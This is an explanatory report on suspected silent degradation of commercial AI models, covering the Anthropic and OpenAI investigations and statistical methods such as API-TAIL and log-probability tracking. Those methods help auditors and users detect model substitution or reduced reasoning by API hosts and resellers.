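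Anthropic's denials are consistent with this, because a lower default that applies all day does not make quality depend on load. The April report also contains the broader sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models". Anthropic left the model unchanged but set it to think less by default, knowing that the answers would be slightly worse. An engineer can call that a change to the product rather than to the model, but a subscriber who pays for the answers might not see the difference.

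### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints after it launched GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent, on 15 September 2025. Neither its employees' experience nor its main product statistics showed a problem, but in late October it assigned a group of engineers to spend a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. OpenAI published the results on 31 October in a report signed by Thibault Sottiaux and his team. They reported finding no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

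The engineers first tried to simplify the product. They moved all employees to the version that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of software on or off. They also extended the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and more than 100 reports came in each day.

To find patterns that no user could have seen, OpenAI then built statistical models to predict whether people came back to Codex. The models used details such as software version, time of day, subscription plan and type of chip. People seemed slightly less likely to return after some older hardware had handled their requests. OpenAI also tested each type of hardware directly, found slight problems with the older machines, and took them out of service.

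Compaction was a bigger factor. When a conversation has almost filled the context window (the amount of text the model can take in), Codex asks the model to write a summary, deletes the conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI confirmed in tests that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. Some people therefore got worse results from the same model because they worked in longer sessions. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning advising users to start new conversations more often.

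The engineers also found a bug that made the model change languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some reports described Codex deleting a file and writing it again when an edit failed, which is harmless unless something interrupts it halfway. Tests of two months of changes to the instructions, and of every version of the program since 0.40, found no loss. In one comparison of what the model received over several months, the only difference was two extra line breaks, which had no effect.

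OpenAI's report gives no figures for how much the old hardware or the compactions lowered quality, so it is impossible to say how many complaints they explain. Unlike Anthropic, which denied doing so, OpenAI does not say whether it reduces quality when its servers are busy. None of the faults it describes looks like a hidden way to cut costs, though compaction does reduce the amount of text the server has to process.

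### The reduced effort of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, users suspected that the company had lowered the model's "juice value", an internal number that sets how much it reasons.

An OpenAI executive confirmed part of this. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026), Sottiaux, who by then headed the company's core products, wrote on X that his team was experimenting with different levels of reasoning, especially for tasks that several agents share. He said the team had briefly reduced Sol's reasoning in a test and then restored the original value.

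The article only paraphrases Sottiaux's statement and does not report how far the value fell, how long the test lasted, how many people it included, or whether their results got worse. It mentions no announcement before or during the test, so the reduction appears to have been unannounced. OpenAI's temporary reduction in effort is therefore reasonably well established, but the claim that it made Sol noticeably worse is unconfirmed.

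The stated purpose was again to save tokens for users, and Sottiaux was responding to complaints that Sol used up their allowances too quickly. Willison (2026) quotes another of his posts, from 12 July, which announced changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board" and promised to quantify the effect later. Android Authority reports 10% more usage from improvements in how OpenAI runs the model. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* likewise describes savings in the models, the servers and the harness. Such savings can leave the answers unchanged, but "more efficient" could also mean that the model reasons less, and users could not tell from the 12 July post alone which was meant.

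OpenAI also cut Sol's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 during the same days to reduce usage, according to Android Authority. This change may have mattered more. A session that runs through a million tokens would then fill the window and need compaction three times instead of twice, and OpenAI had found the previous October that each additional compaction makes the agent less accurate. Android Authority does not report that this reduction ended within days, as the test of lower reasoning did.

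### How far to trust a company's own account

These reports are most convincing where the company admits embarrassing mistakes. Anthropic didn't have to reveal that a routing error reached 16% of requests, or that three of its changes to Claude Code had gone wrong in seven weeks. Outsiders can also compare the exact dates with their own records.

Omissions are harder to assess. Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the Claude Code issues "in full", but its report doesn't discuss adaptive thinking or complaints that Claude Code hands work to the cheaper Haiku model. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who said that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user referred to the phrase "short and concise", so Anthropic may have deleted the word limits and kept an older instruction. The company could settle these questions by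 publishing its prompts and test results with the report.

Independent measurements from the same weeks are no substitute for a provider's own investigation. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan gives no details of the tasks or the method, so the figure is hard to interpret. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and about 30% for OpenAI's models. These results show a difference between companies, but they are not evidence that Claude got worse in March or April, since the two Opus models scored almost the same.

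Formal evaluations by outsiders usually serve a purpose other than investigating complaints. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the July complaints. It had unusually good access, including to the model's unedited reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR tested a version that OpenAI supplied for the evaluation, so its results don't show what effort setting a ChatGPT subscriber got two weeks later.

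An outside developer, Fitch, found a fault in Codex that OpenAI's investigation had missed. The fault, which Fitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its investigation. Codex started programs with different settings from the ones they would have received in the user's own terminal. The programs could then fall back to other behaviour without an error message, which Fitch connects with vague reports that Codex felt slow. OpenAI's engineers had tested that version and found nothing, perhaps because the fault appeared only in certain setups. On 8 January 2026, Fitch reported the fault with its cause and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI had a fix the next day.

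He could do this because the part of Codex that runs on a user's computer is public, so anyone can read the code and try it. The servers that run the model are closed, so an outsider has to send them requests and study the answers to find out whether they have changed.

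## Statistical audits of model endpoints

An auditor can send the same set of many prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a named model to other programs) and to a genuine copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance. Hundreds of replies are more informative than one, because a model answers the same question differently each time and a single reply rarely shows which model wrote it.

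Statistical audits work best for open models such as Llama, since anyone can download their parameters and run a genuine copy. Many companies host these models, and a host can profit by billing for one model and answering with a cheaper or altered one, a practice researchers call model substitution. A good test seldom flags an honest host (a low false-alarm rate) and usually catches a dishonest one (high power).

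### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs nothing from the endpoint except text. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from both sources, lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt, and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

distance = (average agreement within the reference replies) + (average agreement within the endpoint's replies) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

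The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between a set of replies from the genuine model and a set from the endpoint. It adds the average agreement within each set and subtracts twice the average agreement between the sets. Suppose two replies from the genuine model agree at 12 positions on average, as do two replies from the endpoint. If a genuine reply and an endpoint reply also agree at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If the endpoint runs an altered model and the agreement between the sets drops to 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4.

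Some distance between the two sets of replies will appear by chance even if their sources are identical. To find out how much, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the endpoint, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantized or had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. When they swapped one model for another, the test always detected the change, except within the Llama family. It distinguished the large version of Llama 3.1 from the small one only 75% of the time, although substituting the small one would be an obvious way for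 a Llama host to save money.

"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The false-alarm rate was set at 1%, so fewer than one of the 31 endpoints would be expected to fail by chance. Most audits cost only cents, and none cost more than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

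The eleven failures are good evidence that the endpoints behaved differently from Meta's model, but not that the hosts had cheated. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, yet its sample replies mainly look less varied. A host can make replies less varied by changing how the server picks tokens, without changing the model itself. In the example above, if the endpoint's replies agree with one another at 20 positions and with the reference at 14, the distance is 12 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 4, the same as for the altered model.

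A large distance does not always mean lower quality. On a programming benchmark, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints' accuracy differed.

### A test with one reply per prompt

An audit that sends the same prompt ten times is easy to recognise, and a dishonest host could answer those prompts with the genuine model. To avoid this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and can use ordinary questions from real users.

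The auditor generates 100 replies to the same prompt with the genuine model and gives every reply a score. To calculate it, the auditor looks up where each token stood in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that position, and averages over the reply. A token that was the model's first choice counts as 0, and one that was its tenth choice counts as 2.3. The endpoint's reply then gets a rank among the 100:

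r = (number of reference replies with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. Over 100 prompts, about ten ranks should fall between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A different model will more often choose tokens that the genuine one considers unlikely, so its ranks tend to pile up near 1. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and measures their departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

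ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th rank would be if the ranks were evenly spread, and r₍ᵢ₎ is where it actually is.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with that of Gao and colleagues on quantized models. They varied the share of replies that came from the quantized version from none to all and averaged the power over that range:

| Model and precision | Rank test | Distance test |
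|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test detected 8-bit versions of Mistral or Gemma any better than a test that flags endpoints at random 5% of the time, which would score 0.05. Users have little reason to object to a version that writes practically the same text, so missing one is not a serious problem. Detecting a 4-bit version also doesn't show that its answers are worse, since the earlier quantization experiments found one 4-bit setting to be lossless.

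Zhu and colleagues also tested live hosts. Both tests clearly flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two companies, Nebius and Novita. The distance test flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face every time, but the rank test flagged it only 19% of the time. The difference came from a missing space at the start of each reply, which moved every character one place to the left, so the replies hardly matched at any position. When the researchers restored the space, the distance test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

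### Substitution that is hard to detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a host could escape an audit. The simplest way is to choose a substitute model that writes almost like the original. They trained four text classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, using 10,000 replies from each version. The classifiers were correct 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier on models from different families.

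Asking a model what it is does not help auditors much. The models that Cai and colleagues tested usually identified their family and developer correctly but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A host can also add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" to make a different model give the expected name.

Benchmark scores are a weak check on whether a host is serving the genuine model, because a lower-precision version can score about the same. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%, while the 8-bit version did better on a set of hard science questions. A host can also recognise questions from a published benchmark and send only those to the genuine model.

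The most general way to escape detection is to substitute only some of the replies. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit model into those of a larger Llama model, the distance test lost its power once the substituted share fell to 20%, flagging the endpoint about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag one that made no substitutions.

The formula explains why small shares are so hard to see. If a host substitutes a share q of its replies, the expected distance is

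distance at share q = q² × distance at full substitution

If a host uses the altered model for 20% of replies, the distance is 4% of its full value, and at 10% it is 1%. In the earlier example, the distance was 4 when the host always used the altered model. If the host used it for one reply in ten, the distance would be 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from the random variation between replies.

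Cai and colleagues also point out that audits can raise false alarms. Even when they told hosts to choose the most likely token at every step, which should remove randomness, the hosts' replies to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy. Differences in hardware and serving software are enough to change the text. Where a host provides token probabilities, they are a stronger signal than the text alone, but they also vary with the software, and the host can stop providing them.

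### How honest hosts differ

Anyone who serves a language model has to choose settings that affect every reply, and no single choice is correct. Temperature controls how varied the replies are. The server divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5. Many hosts also exclude very unlikely tokens, with a cut-off that varies by host.

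Other settings prevent annoying behaviour. Models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, so some hosts apply a penalty that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Some add a system prompt, a standing instruction hidden from the user, to control the model's tone or tell it what it is. All of these hosts serve the model they advertise, but its replies differ statistically from those of a copy with other settings.

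An auditor can request a particular temperature, but some hosts ignore the request, and many do not document their other settings. The auditor therefore has to test whether any honest configuration could have produced the replies, not just whether the endpoint matches one reference copy. Statisticians call the hypothesis that one of several honest configurations produced the replies a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting both full and 16-bit precision as honest, but they did not allow for other settings.

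Allowing for differences between honest configurations makes the older tests much weaker. In the distance example, the honest host with less varied replies had a distance of 4, a hundred times the 0.04 of the host that substituted one reply in ten. A threshold high enough to pass the honest host would never catch the dishonest one. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of both older tests so that a range of honest configurations would pass, then substituted 10% of 200 short replies. Neither test ever detected the substitution.

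### Counting the replies that do not fit

API-TAIL, the method Mei and colleagues propose instead, distinguishes partial substitution of the model from honest changes in settings. A higher temperature or a penalty shifts all replies a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few replies that would be odd at any temperature. The method removes the shift common to all replies and then counts the odd ones.

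To begin with, the auditor runs each reply through a genuine copy of the claimed model and records how surprising every token was. The surprise of a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect at each point in the text and how much it should vary. The score of a reply is its excess surprise, measured in standard deviations:

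z(T) = Σ (sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)) / √(Σ σₜ²(T))

In this formula, sₜ is the surprise of the t-th token, Hₜ is the expected surprise at that point, σₜ² is its variance, and T is the temperature the auditor assumes. If a reply of 100 tokens has an expected total surprise of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual total is 115, then z is 3.5.

The auditor does not know the host's temperature, so the next step is to fit one to the whole batch. The method tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores come closest to adding up to zero:

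T̂ = the T that minimises |Σ zᵣ(T)|

The sum runs over all replies r. Because a temperature is fitted, a host that serves the genuine model at an unusual temperature no longer looks suspicious. The fit also absorbs much, but not all, of the effect of penalties and system prompts.

The auditor then counts the replies that still have a score above 3:

K = number of replies with zᵣ(T̂) > 3

To decide how many are too many, the auditor generates replies with the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, cut-offs, penalties, precisions and system prompts. For each configuration, the auditor simulates many audits and finds the value of K that 95% of them do not exceed. The threshold τ is the highest of these values:

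flag the endpoint if K > τ, where τ = the largest 95th percentile of K in any honest configuration

For long replies from one of the models in the study, the threshold τ was 5, so an endpoint was flagged only if at least six of 200 replies scored above 3. Suppose a host substitutes 10% of its replies and no honest reply scores above 3. If half of the substituted replies score that high, the test catches the host about 94% of the time. If only a tenth of them do, it catches the host less than 2% of the time. The test's power therefore depends mainly on how often the substitute model's replies are very unlikely under the claimed model.

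### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They used short replies of at most 30 tokens with fixed settings, and longer ones of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. The table gives the power when a host substitutes each of 200 replies with a probability of 10%:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
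|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another company's host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
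| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings. The three exceptions all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With long replies from the developer's platform, the test never detected the substitution. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help, and even when a quarter of the replies came from the older model, the detection rate was only 7%. The test detected the same older model 69% of the time when its replies came from another host, so a substitute's settings can prevent detection.

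The difficulty of detecting the older release matters less if the host wants to save money. That release has as many parameters as the new one, so it costs about as much to run, apart from any saving from fuller batches. The smaller, cheaper substitutes were much easier to detect.

Mei and colleagues audited 26 endpoints they considered honest, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. Most had false-alarm rates below 0.005, and the highest rate was 0.069. Whether these rates are low enough depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 5 of 100 hosts substitute a tenth of their replies and the test catches 69% of those hosts. It would flag three or four dishonest hosts. If all 95 honest hosts had a false-alarm rate of 0.069, it would also flag six or seven of them. If their rates were below 0.005, it would flag fewer than one on average.

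The test can wrongly flag an honest endpoint if the list of honest configurations is too narrow. When the researchers left penalties out of the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. They had found earlier that this endpoint applies a fairly strong penalty. Another host, which openly documents that it adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. An auditor unaware of the prompt could easily have accused the host of substitution, but the researchers did not count it among the 26.

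#### How far to trust the results

TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind the paper, developed the method and also adapted the older tests for the comparison. The adapted distance test may have been at a disadvantage because it used two replies per prompt instead of the usual ten. But in a separate check with ten replies per prompt, the distance test still failed to detect two substitutes for Qwen, even when they supplied a quarter of the replies.

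The researchers also simulated the substitutions by mixing real replies from the substitute with replies they had generated themselves using the claimed model. They knew exactly which replies they had substituted, but they did not catch a host that was actually cheating. A host that knew about the test could use the genuine model for prompts on which its substitute tends to stand out.

They also could not be certain that the hosts of the 26 endpoints were honest. They relied on the hosts' statements, documentation, and a short check of whether each host applied the requested temperature. But if a host had secretly been mixing in a much cheaper model, the test would probably have flagged it often. The low flag rates are therefore some evidence that these hosts did not replace a tenth or more of their replies with those of a clearly different model.

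This result does not mean that hosts have become more honest since 2024, when Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, because the two studies covered different models and hosts, and the older test could flag an honest host for its settings. API-TAIL also misses some changes that a customer might care about. When replies were short, it rarely flagged endpoints that stored the models at 4 bits.

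Sending two hundred requests for an audit costs less than $0.16, and scoring the replies takes two to eight minutes on one data-centre chip.

### Resellers of closed models

API-TAIL and the rank test require the claimed model's parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. An auditor can still check companies that resell access to these models by comparing their replies with those from the developer's own API, which are assumed to be genuine.

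Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, services that offer many companies' models through one connection. They asked 55 questions in mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and required each reply to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. They trained classifiers on replies from the official APIs to recognise 24 models by features such as the number of steps, the length of the reply and whether the answer was correct.

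On the official API, the classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5's replies. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The lowest scores are hard to explain if those gateways passed every request to GPT-5. A middling score is more ambiguous, since a gateway that adds its own instructions could change the format or length of the replies without changing the model.

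Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations to see whether the model remembered a name and a preference from the beginning. GPT-4o on the official API passed the check at turn 24 in all five conversations, but at one gateway it passed in only one. The gateway may have used a weaker model or dropped part of the conversation to save tokens. Another gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices implied, although 90% of its replies appeared to come from that model.

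In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that offer closed models, often in countries where the developers do not sell them, without disclosing how they get access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, so model substitution could affect published research as well as customers. From September to December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers.

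One audit of 24 model endpoints used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. Eleven of the endpoints matched a model other than the one they advertised. Replies from two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and replies from two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints most resembled those of the DeepSeek version that does not reason before answering. In a trial on endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

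At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by mistake. Eleven failed, but not all of these failures look like attempts to save money. One reseller's endpoint advertised as GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's advertised as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. Two more endpoints matched a newer version of Gemini than the one advertised. The trial did not include pairs as similar as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so the program may confuse such models more than 3% of the time.

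The GPT-5 result is also uncertain. On a set of difficult competition problems, the two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points lower than the official GPT-5. A model with nine billion parameters would probably do much worse. The resellers may have mixed the two models, or the fingerprint may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

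A yes-or-no result also gives little information about the extent of the substitution, and it matters a great deal to a customer whether a reseller replaces 2% of the replies or 60%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method called IRIS that estimates what share of requests a gateway sends to another model and names that model. IRIS distinguishes models about as well as an existing fingerprint classifier, so its main contribution is the estimate.

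### Why these tests do not settle the question for ChatGPT or Claude

When the developer itself runs the assistant, the auditor has no independent copy to compare it with. API-TAIL would need GPT-6's probabilities for every possible token, and only OpenAI can calculate them. The distance test needs only text, so an auditor could save replies from an endpoint and compare them with replies collected a month later. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the first replies came from the model the company advertised or whether the change made the answers worse.

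The official API is not a reliable reference for a chat subscription either. ChatGPT's harness and routing should make its replies differ from the API's even if OpenAI does exactly what it promises.

These tests can also miss reduced effort, because a model that reasons less is still the same model. In the study of shadow APIs, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of the questions in a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but they could not confirm this. A limit that cut off part of the text might have had a similar effect.

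## How users of a closed assistant can check it, and what providers could disclose

Subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude have no genuine copy of the model to test against, but they can compare the assistant's current answers with its earlier ones. To do this, they have to give it the same tasks at different times, under the same conditions, often enough to rule out chance. They also have to start before anything seems wrong, because otherwise they will have no results from before any decline.

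### A private test

The tasks should resemble the user's own work. ezyang (2025) argues that popular benchmarks mostly do not. Of the three coding benchmarks in Google's main table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one took its problems from programming contests and another from teaching exercises. The model is also less likely to have trained on private tasks, and the provider is less likely to recognise them.

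Fullscript's *benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes how the company runs such a test. It gives tasks to a complete coding agent rather than a bare model, so the results include the effects of the harness. The code is graded by hidden tests that must fail before the change and pass after it, so an agent can't succeed by doing nothing.

A summary or a letter needs a human grader. The grader should see old and new answers in random order, without dates or model names, because someone who has read that Claude got worse may otherwise be biased against the newer answers.

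The user should keep the model, effort setting, subscription plan and custom instructions the same in both periods. Each task needs a new conversation with memory off, and a coding agent also needs a fresh copy of the files. Spreading the runs over several days and times of day avoids mistaking the effects of one busy evening for a permanent change.

For each run, the user should log the time, the app's version, the model name, the effort setting, the input, output and reasoning token counts, and the stop reason, which shows whether the answer finished or hit a limit. APIs report most of this, while chat apps show only some of it. If the success rate later falls and reasoning tokens have fallen too, reduced effort is a plausible cause. If more runs end at a limit, a cap is more likely. If neither has changed, the user should look for another cause, such as a new model or new hidden instructions.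 In all these cases, the user can't determine the provider's motive from the log.

Users who start checking late can rerun old requests, but rerunning only the ones that worked makes an unchanged model look worse. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a model always solves 60, never solves 10, and has a two-thirds chance of solving each of the other 30. It solves about 80 on the first try. If the user reruns only those 80, the model will solve about 73 of them, an apparent fall from 100% to 92%. Rerunning all 100 avoids this error.

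### Why a few prompts cannot settle the matter

Suppose an assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 75%. A user who tries ten tasks has a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer successes before the fall and a 22% chance after it, so a result that low is weak evidence that anything has changed.

A common standard for such tests is a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The number of runs this requires in each period is approximately

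n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

Here d is the fall in the success rate, and c is the share of matched pairs of old and new runs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. The chosen false-alarm rate and power determine the factor 7.85.

If the two periods use unrelated tasks, c is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.35, and the user needs about 1,090 runs per period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,940 runs per period, because the number needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

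Using the same tasks in both periods reduces c, because easy tasks succeed both times and impossible ones fail both times. If the 30 uncertain tasks in the earlier example now succeed half the time instead of two thirds, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 75%, but only about 15 of the 100 tasks have a different result. With c at 0.15, about 460 runs per period are enough.

The user doesn't need 460 different tasks. Running 50 tasks nine times each in both periods gives about the same precision, although the conclusion then applies only to those 50 tasks. With 30 tasks and five runs of each, the user could reliably detect a fall of about 9 points, but not a much smaller one.

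Even the smaller numbers of runs are expensive for agent work. The maker of MarginLab, a public tracker of Claude Code, estimated that 50 programming tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, 460 runs per period would cost about $900 to $1,400.

Reduced effort is much easier to detect than its effect on quality, because a token count contains more information than a pass or a fail. Suppose reasoning averages 8,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 4,000 across runs. Detecting a cut to 6,000 tokens takes about 63 runs per period, even if the tasks in the two periods are unrelated. A user with a modest budget can therefore detect shorter reasoning well before they can tell whether the answers are worse.

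### Public trackers

Some websites run such tests for everyone. MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change counts as statistically significant if it reaches about 13.8 points in a day's 50 runs, 4.8 points in 350 runs, or 2.3 points in 1,400.

A real fall of 5 points would cross the daily threshold on only about one day in nine, but would nearly always cross the monthly one. Testing every day with a 5% false-alarm rate also produces about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. The monthly figure is therefore far more useful, but it can miss a fault that lasts only a day or two.

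In early 2026, a participant in a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, reported that MarginLab showed a significant drop of about 4% over the past month. Another, who said he was a co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench, thought the sample was too small. He said he would use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. He added that overloaded servers could cause some of the variation. But if busy servers make answers worse, users would want a tracker to measure that.

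A member of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. It may have contributed to the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it, because to lower a 30-day average by 4 points in two days, it would have had to lower the success rate by 60 points on those days.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude on 50 difficult science questions twice a day through an ordinary subscription. Its maker removed 27 results, 21 of them because the run hit a usage cap or the servers partly failed. Removing them keeps the rest comparable but may also exclude some of the service's worst periods. A science test also can't show whether an agent leaves long programming tasks unfinished.

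Another site, AI Stupid Level, runs coding tests every four hours. According to the site's *How we test AI models and detect drift*, each model attempts every task seven times, and the median is the result. This reduces noise but hides occasional faults. For example, in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error in 2025, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If the seven attempts had been routed independently, four or more would have been affected only about 1.5% of the time, so the median would nearly always have come from an unaffected attempt.

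AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* explains that the site looks for lasting declines by adding up small deviations. In a simple version, each run adds its shortfall from the usual score, minus a small allowance for noise, to a running total that never falls below zero. Suppose the usual score is 80, the allowance is 1 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 10. If the score falls to 77 and stays there, each run adds 2, and the alarm sounds after six runs. A single score of 75 adds only 4, and the total falls back to zero as scores return to normal.

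AI Stupid Level's headline score gives coding a weight of 50% and reasoning and tool use 25% each (*Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)*). A 4-point fall in the reasoning score alone therefore lowers the headline score by only 1 point. The site tests models through their APIs, so its tests would have missed the faults in Claude Code's harness in spring 2026.

AI Stupid Level keeps its tasks private and doesn't let AI providers invest in it. But independent testing costs money, and on 24 September 2026 the site stopped paying for reasoning and tool-use tests of five older models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and left visitors to fund them.

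Some trackers publish too little for readers to judge their claims. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's success rate fell from a baseline of 65% to 52%. He calls the drop statistically significant but doesn't give the sample size in the post. With 50 tasks, a 13-point difference on one day would fall just short of significance. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, so he benefits if readers worry about relying on one provider.

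Code Canary uses programmers' ratings instead of a benchmark. Programmers take about ten seconds to rate the quality of an agent's code and report how many corrections it needed (*Introducing: Code Canary*, 2026). The ratings cover real work, including long tasks that benchmarks leave out. But the raters know which tool they used and may have read that it got worse, so a wave of complaints could lower the ratings even if the model hasn't changed.

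### Detecting a silent change from a few tokens

Asking an assistant which model it is proves little. Cai and colleagues found that a hidden instruction can make a model give a false name. The advertised model can also get its own name wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model.

Researchers have had more success with tests that ignore the meaning of the reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the letter "x" every hour and asked for a single token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a 61% chance has a value of about −0.5.

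These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because other requests in the batch affect the rounding. The method therefore compares averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of the i-th token in the earlier and later period, and n is the number of tokens compared. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −2.0 to −1.8, S is 0.2. Shuffling the samples between the periods, as in the distance test, shows whether a value this large could be due to chance.

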